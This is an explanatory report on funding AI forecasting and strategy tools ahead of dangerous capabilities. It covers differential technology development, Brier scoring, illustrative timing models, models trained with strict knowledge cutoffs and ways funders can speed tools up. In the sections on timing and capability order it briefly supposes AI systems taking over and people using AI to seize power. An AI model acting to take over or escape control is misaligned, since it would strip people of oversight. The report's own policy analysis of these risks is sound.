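# Funding AI Forecasting and Strategy Tools Ahead of Dangerous AI Capabilities

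## What the strategy proposes and the terms it uses

AI forecasting and strategy tools are computer programs, usually built on a large language model, that estimate how likely future events are, work through possible scenarios, or help people compare policies. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has argued for developing these tools before the AI capabilities that could do the most harm. They expect governments and AI companies to face decisions about advanced AI soon, with little time to make them and possibly with human survival at stake. They think many of the worst outcomes would come from mistakes that better foresight could prevent. Their work is part of a field called AI for epistemics, which builds AI systems that help people find out what is true and what is likely to happen.

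Suppose a government has a few weeks to decide whether to join a treaty capping the computing power that any developer may use to train an AI model. An official asks a forecasting system whether the treaty would hold. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines how the system could answer. It would turn the question into several precise ones, perhaps with the official's help, such as "Will any signatory exceed the cap within two years?" and "Will any refuse entry to inspectors?" For each, it would look up how often comparable agreements have failed, search for other relevant evidence and give a probability, noting how the precise question may differ from what the official wanted to know. The official could then ask again with stricter inspections added to the treaty. The strategy is to pay for such a system now, so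 that the government has it and has reason to trust it before anyone trains the models that the treaty would restrain.

### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanorobots could be terminal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, he favoured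 promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it.

Bostrom also put superintelligence on his list of technologies to get early, in part because it "could advise us on policy". The newer proposal is to get that advice first, from systems that do not yet have a superintelligence's other powers.

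Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took the idea to a wider policy audience. They defined it by relative timing: some technologies reduce the risks of others, and governments or funders can exploit this by changing which comes first. Sandbrink and colleagues, in the post that announced their preprint, sorted technologies into four kinds, which climate change illustrates well:

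- Risk-increasing technologies cause the harm, as a coal-fired power station does.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does when an operator fits it to the station.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. A sea wall is an example.
- Substitute technologies deliver a similar benefit at less risk, as wind and solar power do.

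A forecasting tool fits this scheme loosely. It is most like the sea wall, because it doesn't change the dangerous AI system itself. Unlike a sea wall, it protects people only if someone acts on its forecasts.

Sandbrink and colleagues said the approach requires being able to foresee a technology's effects and shift its timing, and found that both are "sometimes viable". They also came to describe the approach more modestly. The Oxford archive lists *Differential technology development* with the subtitle "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks", but the version last revised in December 2023 calls the approach an "innovation governance consideration", one lens among others.

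How much weight to put on acceleration depends on how well bans work. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, reviewed historical bans in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, from Canada's prohibition of margarine to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. He concluded that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop in secret, when incentives are strong and when many parties have a say. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions for success and some for failure, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but the commercial and military incentives are very strong.

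"Def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, is a newer label for speeding up technologies that protect society. It keeps the accelerating half of Bostrom's idea. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the proposal as def/acc for AI, focused mainly on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and as the part of differential technology development that speeds up safety-increasing uses of AI. Forethought still wanted some effort to go into slowing risky developments, but judged it less promising and less neglected. Its reasons were that a developer can build a helpful tool without anyone's consent, whereas delay needs broad agreement, and that nearly everyone welcomes beneficial applications, while attempts at delay create opponents. The point about consent seems right, but the point about goodwill is weaker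 for strategy tools than for, say, pathogen screening, because a government's rivals have little reason to welcome its improved foresight.

### How the proposal took shape

The researcher Lukas Finnveden published an early and detailed version, *Project ideas*, in January 2024 and credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman. He argued that very few people want AI systems to seize power, so most of the danger comes from someone underestimating a risk that turns out to be real. Trusted analysis of that risk would therefore be very valuable, and AI might also help draft treaties and monitoring schemes. He called for work to speed up AI's ability to forecast, reason about philosophical questions and spot dishonest persuasion. He preferred methods that get more out of existing models to those that make the models themselves more capable. A typical example is scaffolding, which is software around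 a language model that improves its work on a task through techniques such as search, repeated sampling and aggregation.

Much of Finnveden's list concerned institutions. He suggested a non-partisan government agency, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, that would use frontier AI to advise on policy. The Congressional Budget Office has given the US Congress independent budget analysis since the 1970s. The new agency would make a government less dependent on AI companies' advisers. He thought it would be easier to found early, before any party knows which side of a controversy the AI's analysis will favour.

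In August 2024, Finnveden narrowed the technical part in a second piece, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* It separates AI that is good at understanding the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) from AI that is good at building things (coding, robotics, AI research itself). Finnveden suspected, but was not confident, that the world is safer if AI improves at understanding before it improves at building. He also gave reasons to think that one can improve faster than the other. Building usually allows quicker feedback from experiments and can rely more on exact mathematical models, while understanding requires drawing on messy evidence from many disciplines and correcting for political bias. He advised funders and researchers to choose durable projects, meaning ones that more computing power will not make redundant and that industry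 has no strong reason to pursue. He also advised them to show AI companies and governments early what AI advice can do.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) argues that by the time the listed applications matter greatly, more than half of the people working on existential risk could reasonably be on related projects, and that "perhaps around 30%" should already focus on them. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. It rates the area "sometimes recommended" and suggests that something like a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people work on it, since nobody yet knows which projects will help and some could do harm. The profile acknowledges that it draws extensively on Forethought's article, so it is not an independent assessment.

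The two recommendations are hard to compare because Forethought gave a percentage of the field and 80,000 Hours gave a rough number of people. In a field of a thousand people, Forethought's 30% would be three hundred, which fits 80,000 Hours' "a few hundred". The recommendations also differ in scope. Forethought's share includes people who automate AI safety research or build pandemic monitoring, and 80,000 Hours left those people out of its profile. Neither organisation said how many people should work on forecasting and strategy tools in particular, or how much money the tools need.

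By February 2026 Forethought had moved from arguing for the tools to specifying them. The *Design sketches* propose three tools: one that makes forecasts on request, one that plans scenarios on request, and one that automatically analyses public information about what powerful actors are doing and why. For forecasting, Forethought asked developers to build a rough working version, collect text with strict cut-off dates for testing methods, and set up a platform that generates questions automatically and compares systems on them. Forethought's best guess was that such tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it called this a judgement worth revisiting.

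Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI systems do much of the development work. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, but computing power, users' trust and ground truth (an independent record of the right answers, used to train or score a system) would be scarce. Forethought believed that investors were probably already interested in forecasting and that ground truth was less of a problem there than in other areas, so the most useful near-term spending might be on data, for instance on models trained only on text from before a fixed date. This proposal is much narrower than a general call to fund forecasting tools.

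All these authors also want other tools. The series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, includes tools that trace where a claim came from, flag misleading rhetoric, negotiate on behalf of several parties or verify compliance with an agreement without revealing secrets. This report doesn't cover fact-checking, negotiation or treaty verification, which raise problems of their own. In the treaty example, a forecasting tool estimates beforehand how likely a signatory is to cheat, whereas a verification tool would check whether it is cheating.

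### Judgmental forecasting and its scores

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of events that have too few precedents for a statistical model, such as the failure of an AI treaty. Meteorologists, by contrast, can check a physical model against thousands of similar days. A forecaster usually takes a starting rate from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and then adjusts it for what is different about the current case. The starting rate may depend on which class the forecaster chooses, since an AI treaty is a little like arms-control, environmental and trade agreements, and these may have failed at different rates.

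Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues made the term familiar through tournaments that a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2011. Forethought means this level of accuracy when it writes of "superforecaster-level" answers on request.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all the questions. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose that a system gave these three forecasts about an invented treaty:

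| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will ten states sign by 30 June? | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will a signatory refuse an inspection by 31 December? | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will our parliament ratify by 31 December? | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.163. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so the system did better than that despite its miss on ratification. A bolder system that gave 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95 would have scored about 0.303, worse than answering 50% every time, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Forecasters also minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals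 *q*.

Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, because easy questions give everyone low scores. Some tournaments also add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Three questions are far too few to show calibration, and calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 30% of a long run of questions resolve "yes". Someone who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who can tell the likelier half from the less likely half, and correctly gives 50% to one and 10% to the other, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.17. An official deciding about a treaty needs forecasts that are well calibrated and also distinguish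 likelier events from less likely ones. Forethought conceded that current language models have inconsistent calibration, and that past rates help least on some of the most important questions.

Finnveden pointed out that the most helpful forecasts are conditional on something the user can affect. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty, for example, would want to know how likely a dangerous training run is if it signs and how likely if it refuses. It will do only one of these, so no one can score the forecast for the other. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore indirect evidence of accuracy on conditional ones, and the official has to judge how far it applies.

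### The conditions the strategy needs

A grant for such a tool reduces risk only if a chain of conditions holds. If each of seven conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all seven would hold about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). These numbers are only illustrative, and most of the conditions can be partly met, so a tool that reaches one ministry late may still do some good.

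1. Timing matters: having the tool earlier changes how some important decision or danger turns out.
2. Money can bring the tool forward, by enough to be ready for that decision.
3. The tool is accurate on the questions that the decision depends on, including unusual ones.
4. The market would not have supplied the same tool at the same time. Without this the grant has no counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it.
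5. People with the power to decide consult the tool and let its answers change what they do.
6. The disputes at stake have factual cruxes, questions whose answers would change what one or both sides believe. If the parties want different things, a better forecast may leave them exactly where they were.
7. The harms stay smaller than the gains. They include misuse by those who already hold power, faster progress in dangerous capabilities, and trust lock-in, in which an early tool keeps its users' trust, deserved or not, because it is already widely used.

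## Why the order in which AI tools arrive might matter

The strategy's first condition is that having a tool earlier changes how some decision or danger turns out. Forethought defended this claim but conceded that nobody is likely to bring an AI tool forward by decades, because companies usually build a valuable application soon after the underlying models can support it. For an application that investors already like, extra money might gain only a few weeks or months. Forethought thought it could gain many months or even years where investors have less incentive to fund the application or where people find it hard to imagine.

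A few months could still matter because AI changes so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training. It estimates that models were improving as if the computing power used to train them grew more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate, three months of progress is equivalent to training with about 2.3 times as much computing power. A forecasting system that runs on last quarter's model may therefore be well behind what is possible, although 2.3 times the computing power doesn't make a system 2.3 times as accurate.

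A few months can also determine which of two capabilities comes first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI forecasting that predicts when and how malicious actors might attack. Health and security agencies can prepare for attacks that are not yet possible if the forecasting comes first, but they are exposed for a month if it comes a month after the weapons help.

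If an AI tool arrives late, people may not be able to make up the lost time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years, but human thought and official timetables don't speed up. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Three months in such a decade would hold two and a half years of change at the old pace, so a tool delayed by three months could come too late for several decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can do research will probably cause an acceleration on this scale. If change is slower than that, a three-month delay matters less, because a government can more often postpone a decision or correct a bad one.

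### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a forecasting tool and the danger it guards against each arrive on a definite date. Let the lag *L* be the number of months by which the tool trails the danger, so *L* is negative if the tool comes first. Suppose also that nobody knows *L*, but that every value from −12 to +24 months is equally likely.

Without funding, the tool comes first with probability 12/36, or one third. If a funder brings it forward by three months, the order reverses only if the tool would have been less than three months late, which has probability 3/36, or about 8%. In the remaining 21/36 of cases, about 58%, the tool still comes too late. These numbers are illustrative and aren't based on measurements of real lags.

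The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. The table gives the chance that a speed-up reverses the order:

| Range of the lag | 2 weeks earlier | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier | 6 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +12 months | 2.8% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| −12 to +24 months | 1.4% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| −24 to +48 months | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Each entry is the speed-up divided by the width of the range. For lags that aren't evenly spread, a short speed-up of *s* months reverses the order with a probability of roughly *s* × *f*(0), where *f*(0) is the probability density at a lag of zero. A short speed-up is therefore likely to help only if the tool and the danger would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time. If the tool's lag is normally distributed with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 3, bringing the tool forward by three months reverses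 the order only about 0.1% of the time. Many tools and dangers depend on the same general-purpose models, which should make their dates move together. This makes a speed-up more likely to reverse the order if the lag is near zero, and less likely if the tool reliably arrives a year after the danger.

A tool that arrives the day before a crisis is also of little use. If officials need six months with the tool before they will rely on it, the chance that it arrives early enough without help falls from 33% to 17%. The three-month speed-up still adds 8 percentage points, because the tool would now be early enough in cases where it would otherwise have arrived three to six months before the danger.

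Whether 8% is worth paying for depends on the stakes. Suppose a decision carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a timely tool would cut this to 9%. The speed-up then lowers the risk by 8.3% of one percentage point, or about 1 in 1,200, before allowing for the strategy's other conditions. That would be a tiny benefit for most products, but it could justify a large grant from someone who thinks human survival is at stake.

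The model also leaves out the good that a late tool can do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger model, and state hazard, which builds up for every month that a dangerous model exists. With state hazard, a tool that arrives nine months late is better than one that arrives a year late. If the lag runs from −12 to +24 months, a three-month speed-up shortens the time exposed without the tool by about 1.9 months on average. If the risk is 1% a month and the tool again cuts it by a tenth, this lowers the total risk by about 0.19 percentage points, more than twice the gain in the one-off case. So the timing argument doesn't depend entirely on getting the tool to arrive before the dangerous model.

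In either case, the benefit depends on how much of the head start remains when the danger arrives. Forethought expected competitors and better general models to wipe out most early leads. But it argued that a short lead can be valuable at a crucial moment, and that some leads grow, for instance when early users generate data for the next version. It advised funders to aim for near-term gains, which are easier to predict, or for general assets such as good datasets, which should outlast any particular model.

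### When AI systems do the research

AI is already taking over some of the work needed to build forecasting and reasoning tools. Scientific American reported in 2026 that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own systems, by the company's count. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers how this trend would change the main constraint on these tools. In about 2024, the constraint was the quality of the models. By 2026, many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the constraint was a shortage of people to develop them. Once AI systems can do that development quickly, compute, users' trust and ground truth become the scarce inputs.

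Some AI tools have far more ground truth than others. Forethought noted that coding systems are so good partly because there is plenty of evidence about which code works. Forecasts can also be scored clearly once events happen, but strategic advice, like conditional forecasts, may never be.

The prospect of AI building these tools gives funders a reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon search for drug candidates far faster than people do, more searching by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Similarly, a forecasting tool that takes ten engineers a year to build in 2026 could take an AI system a week in 2028. Forethought accepted that automation might make the results of present investments trivially easy to copy. It still argued for serious investment before that happens, because the order in which capabilities arrive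 may matter most when everything is moving fast.

Suppose that, in the simple model, automated research makes both the tool and the danger arrive ten times sooner. The range of −12 to +24 months shrinks to −1.2 to +2.4 months, and a nine-day speed-up now has the same 8% chance of reversing the order that a three-month speed-up had before. Much smaller leads therefore become valuable. But a three-month lead in engineering work also shrinks to nine days, because an AI system could do the work that quickly, so the faster pace doesn't make early engineering more valuable.

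Some work can't be sped up with more compute. A forecast about next year still takes a year to resolve. Forethought recommended starting early on data that takes time to gather, such as human judgements of what a wise decision looks like or records of researchers' internal discussions. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that civil servants in sensitive parts of the US and UK governments can't easily use the best publicly available models, and that changing procurement rules and training staff takes time. They also note that a US regulator met to discuss emergency authorization for a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce meetings at least 15 days ahead. If research became ten times faster but the notice period stayed the same, the notice period would account for most of the delay.

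Automation is therefore a reason to spend money now on track records, data and official access rather than on engineers to polish a product that an AI system could soon rebuild. An early product could still be worth funding to get officials used to AI forecasts, despite the risk of trust lock-in.

Automation may or may not put protective tools first without a grant. Chan and colleagues suggest that if forecasting is easier to automate than weapons capabilities, automated research would bring stronger defences at any given level of weapons danger. But they warn that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Progress in strategic advice is also hard to measure, so a funder might do more good by supporting ways to evaluate advice than by supporting a better forecaster for questions that already have clear answers.

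### Which capability, and before what date?

The argument assumes that people can tell a protective capability from a dangerous one. A 2026 forum post, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, challenges the idea of a balance between attack and defence, and says that both def/acc and Bostrom's proposal depend on it. Biosecurity specialists often describe their field as favouring the attacker. Good forecasting tools are much harder to classify, because a forecast of how a government would respond to a cyberattack could help both ministers making plans and an attacker choosing a target. MacAskill and Moorhouse count superhuman strategic advice among the coming dangers, since someone seeking power could use it to play opponents off against one another.

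Chan and colleagues say that for capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses, the important question is whether defenders can deploy them before harmful uses spread. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the argument depend on who gets the tool as well as when it arrives. Uncertainty about whether an earlier tool would help or harm also reduces its expected benefit. If it has a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit is half that of a tool certain to help, and at even odds it is zero.

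The danger may also have no single date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a capability's first demonstration, its practical deployment and the change it brings to society may come at different times. It recommends that security policy respond mainly to demonstrated capabilities, and suggests that labour policy can respond to visible effects on jobs and wages. In the treaty example, a government could want forecasts before negotiations open, before a developer trains the first model that the treaty would restrain, and again when the treaty comes up for renewal. A tool that arrives too late for the negotiations may still be ready in time for the renewal.

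Speed is still valuable, even though this makes "before the danger" a vague target. Suppose there are five decisions, and the tool's lag for each could again be anywhere from −12 to +24 months. Speeding up the tool by three months means it arrives in time for 5 × 3/36, or about 0.4, more decisions on average, even if their dates are closely linked. If each decision matters a fifth as much as the single decision in the original model, the total benefit is the same. The objection is a bigger problem for plans that aim everything at one predicted date, such as the arrival of human-level AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of people using AI to seize power to emerge before the risk of AI itself taking over, so a tool timed for the later risk could arrive too late to help with the earlier one.

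### Speeding up tools or slowing down dangers

In the simple model, delaying the danger by three months has the same effect as bringing the tool forward by three months. Forethought preferred to speed up tools, partly because doing so needs no one's consent. It also thought market competition makes slowing down especially hard, because if one company gives up a profitable line of research, another can take it over.

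Events in 2026 partly support this. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Yet two companies did slow down. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, to its competitive disadvantage. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

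Outsiders have little way to check such a delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that the company kept releasing products that autumn. If the delay was real, it shows that a company can slow down by itself for some weeks, about as much time as Forethought expected a funder to gain for a popular application. It does not show that the whole field could be slowed for a year.

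A delay at one company postpones the danger only until a competitor catches up. If a rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay postpones the danger by only two weeks. A general delay in training also postpones any forecasting tool that needs the new model, so the tool and the dangerous capability still arrive in the same order. But it gives people more time to build tools on existing models and learn to use them.

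Some delays can change the order directly. Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. *'Beyond our control'*, in The Business Times, reported that Amodei wanted Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. A company could use such a wait to build forecasting tools on the new model before the model helps produce a stronger one. This would speed up the protective use relative to the dangerous one, but it needs a law or an agreement, which Forethought hoped to do without.

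If governments could arrange a longer slowdown, it might help much more than speeding up a tool. In the simple model, delaying only the danger by a year has a 12/36 (33%) chance of reversing the order, four times the effect of a three-month speed-up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year of delay might lower total existential risk even if nobody could delay other dangerous technologies, since AI is probably the largest one-off risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that expanding a technology slowly gives people time to learn about its harms as well as to reduce them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks that a very low risk would require many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement because the US lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown needed.

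Gan's model gives some idea of how much a year of safety research could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, which puts that risk at 75% if the leading company moves at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan lets the company spend up to that year entirely on safety research and then resume its original path. In his scenario the company's compute doubles every six months, so after a year's delay its planned capability research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. In one version of this policy the risk falls to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

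Those results depend on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep monthly risk below Gan's ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to enforce a monthly limit on each company's existential risk. They would need an estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened. A forecasting tool might help them a little, although they could not check its record on such events.

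## What a funder can pay for to bring a tool forward

A funder can bring a tool forward only by paying for something that developers are short of. Forethought listed four inputs that a funder could supply: data and ways of scoring the task, scaffolding and further training for existing models, a larger share of computing power, and help with barriers outside AI, such as procurement rules or a poor interface. These inputs differ in cost and in how much of the gain remains when the next generation of models arrives.

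### Data and models that don't know the future

A developer improves a forecasting system by trying several methods and keeping whichever scores best, which requires many questions with known answers. For example, the developer might want to know whether a system does better when it starts from past rates or when it first imagines how the event could come about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true difference in Brier score is 0.01 and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. The developer then needs about 900 independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error, since (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 900. If those questions are about the next five years, the developer has to wait five years for the result.

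Testing a tool on questions about the past could give a result in an afternoon, but ordinary language models were trained on many of the answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training text often contains both a piece of news and later articles about what happened next. For example, a model may learn that a company announced a loan and that its shares then rose sharply. If asked to predict the share price after the announcement, the model can repeat the outcome without reasoning about it, so a good score doesn't show that the forecasting method works.

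A model with a strict knowledge cutoff avoids this problem because its developers train it only on text from before a fixed date. If the text stops at the end of 2015, researchers can ask about 2016 to 2020 and score the answers immediately. In a 2024 piece for Forethought, Finnveden thought such tests would help most with forecasts more than a year ahead. Daily news can supply plenty of short-range training questions, but few long-range forecasts have had time to resolve. He wanted competent models trained without any data from the last 3, 30 or possibly 300 years, to find out which kinds of reasoning hold up over long periods.

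Finance researchers have built several such models to test trading strategies. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) released chat models with clear cutoffs. They described the results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy, since none of that accuracy can come from leaked answers. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took about 2,000 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time to train. At an assumed $2 an hour, all twelve would cost about $48,000, not counting salaries and failed runs.

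Yan and colleagues also measured how much training on later data inflates a model's test results. Their models sorted 61,290 news headlines into good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When they used the previous year's model for each year's headlines, a portfolio based on its answers had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much it varies) of 3.20. When they used the 2024 model for all the headlines, the ratio rose to 3.65. But *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) found that models that forecast share returns from past returns were generally less accurate when trained on later data. Testers therefore can't run an ordinary model and subtract a standard correction for its training on later data.

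Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year of text. Finnveden had called for small trials of this kind, because training in date order might weaken a model and a developer has to commit to it before a big run begins. The results are less encouraging than Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that removing knowledge of the future reduces performance very little. Their larger 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of about the same size, and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter as large. They attributed the gap mostly to scale, but the comparison can't separate the effect of date order from other differences in training.

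*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) went much further back, with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable the model rated the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Improbability increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war. Yet Levine and colleagues found that it could produce some details of that war and of the division of Germany. Later text can enter the training data when filters miss documents with wrong dates or old books with modern footnotes.

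*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists two more: Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on English from before 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) names forecasting of past events as a possible use for such models, but they may be too weak for it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer, but commercial models were far better at writing answers freely. A forecasting system usually has to write out its reasoning, so a method that works on a small historical model might not suit a commercial one. Training a strict-cutoff model as strong as the best commercial ones would probably require an AI company.

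The models will soon be out of date, but developers can reuse much of the data. Yan and colleagues made practice questions and answers for each cutoff year, using only that year's documents. After they trained Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model on these, it averaged 44.0 on seven tests, compared with 40.3 for the version that Kelly and colleagues had trained to follow instructions. A collection of reliably dated text should last just as well, but it is tedious to make. Finnveden noted that websites update old articles in ways that reveal later events, and that Halawi and colleagues dealt with this by using only a few sites with reliable dates, which cut their system off from most of the web. Dating a document too early may give away the answer, which is worse than dating it too late and losing some evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers replayable environments for testing and training forecasting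 systems.

None of this works for people, because they remember what happened. To learn whether an AI system's arguments lead officials towards the truth or mislead them, researchers have to use questions whose answers aren't known yet, and wait for the answers. Finnveden therefore thought that experiments with people might have to start soon, even if better models later make the experiments on AI easy.

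### Benchmarks as targets for developers

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Finnveden argued that a good one can advance a capability for a long time because developers keep working to beat it, whichever model they are using. The funder pays for the test, and the developers do most of the engineering. Clear scores also let a system learn automatically. Forethought gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said in its *Request for Proposals* that it hoped evaluations would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. The call, which closed in February 2026, preferred projects that would publish their results somewhere accessible and keep adding new models.

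Forecasting suits lasting benchmarks because the world keeps producing new questions whose answers no system could have memorized. Finnveden wanted some AI systems to write questions about the next day's news, others to forecast the answers, and others to read the newspaper and grade the forecasts. This process would improve with more computing power, though in 2024 he worried that the models weren't yet good enough to make it easy.

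A benchmark may also lead developers to improve only what it measures. Questions about prices and elections are easy to write and score, so a company could climb the rankings without improving at forecasting whether a treaty will hold. The scores may not impress officials either. Finnveden was unsure whether a special forecasting test would add much to people's general impression of how clever a model is.

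### Scaffolding and post-training

Money for scaffolding mostly pays engineers' salaries. A funder can also pay for post-training, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Finnveden suggested doing this for forecasts up to a year ahead by having systems try different strategies, checking which reasoning scored best, and training models on those examples. Scaffolding and post-training can both improve a tool within months, so a funder doesn't have to wait for a new model.

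If scaffolding makes today's model as accurate as the model due in eight months will be without it, the funder has gained eight months. Whether the scaffolding is still useful after that depends on what it does. A routine that prompts the model to look up how often similar events have happened is useless once a new model does so by default. A secure connection to a ministry's own records still helps, because general models aren't trained on those records. Developers have to repeat any extra training on each new model, although they can reuse the examples.

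Finnveden expected later forecasting systems to drop fixed sequences of steps. He based this on the bitter lesson, AI researchers' name for the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. Like other short leads, an improvement that soon becomes obsolete can still help at a crucial moment. Finnveden added that the engineers would keep the skills they had learned.

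### Computing power

Computing power will matter more once AI systems do most of the research. It can also improve a finished tool by letting it spend longer on each answer. A grant can pay for experiments like those of Yan and colleagues, but it can't buy anything close to the computing power a leading AI company uses. Forethought therefore proposed persuading company leaders and governments to devote some of their computing power to useful tools.

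Finnveden suggested starting forecasting teams inside AI companies because the companies will have the strongest models first and their leaders are among the people whose decisions he most wanted to improve. An outside team could also consult closely with a company, so that the company would be ready to take over the work or give the team special access to its models. Talkie is a small example of such support. Its developers thanked Anthropic and Coefficient Giving for help with funding and computing power.

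A commitment of this kind could outlast several models, but a company can reverse it whenever a commercial product needs the processors. The company would also decide what the tool does and who may use it. As a compromise, Forethought suggested that organisations with less money but better incentives publish evaluations of the tools. Evaluating tools could cost less than building a rival and would give the large companies a reason to make theirs trustworthy.

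### Barriers outside AI

Sometimes a good enough model exists, but the people who need it can't or won't use it. A funder could pay for a simpler interface, for work on privacy, or for someone to take the tool through a government's security review. Privacy matters because an official's questions can show whoever runs the system what the government is worried about, such as whether a treaty would survive one country's withdrawal.

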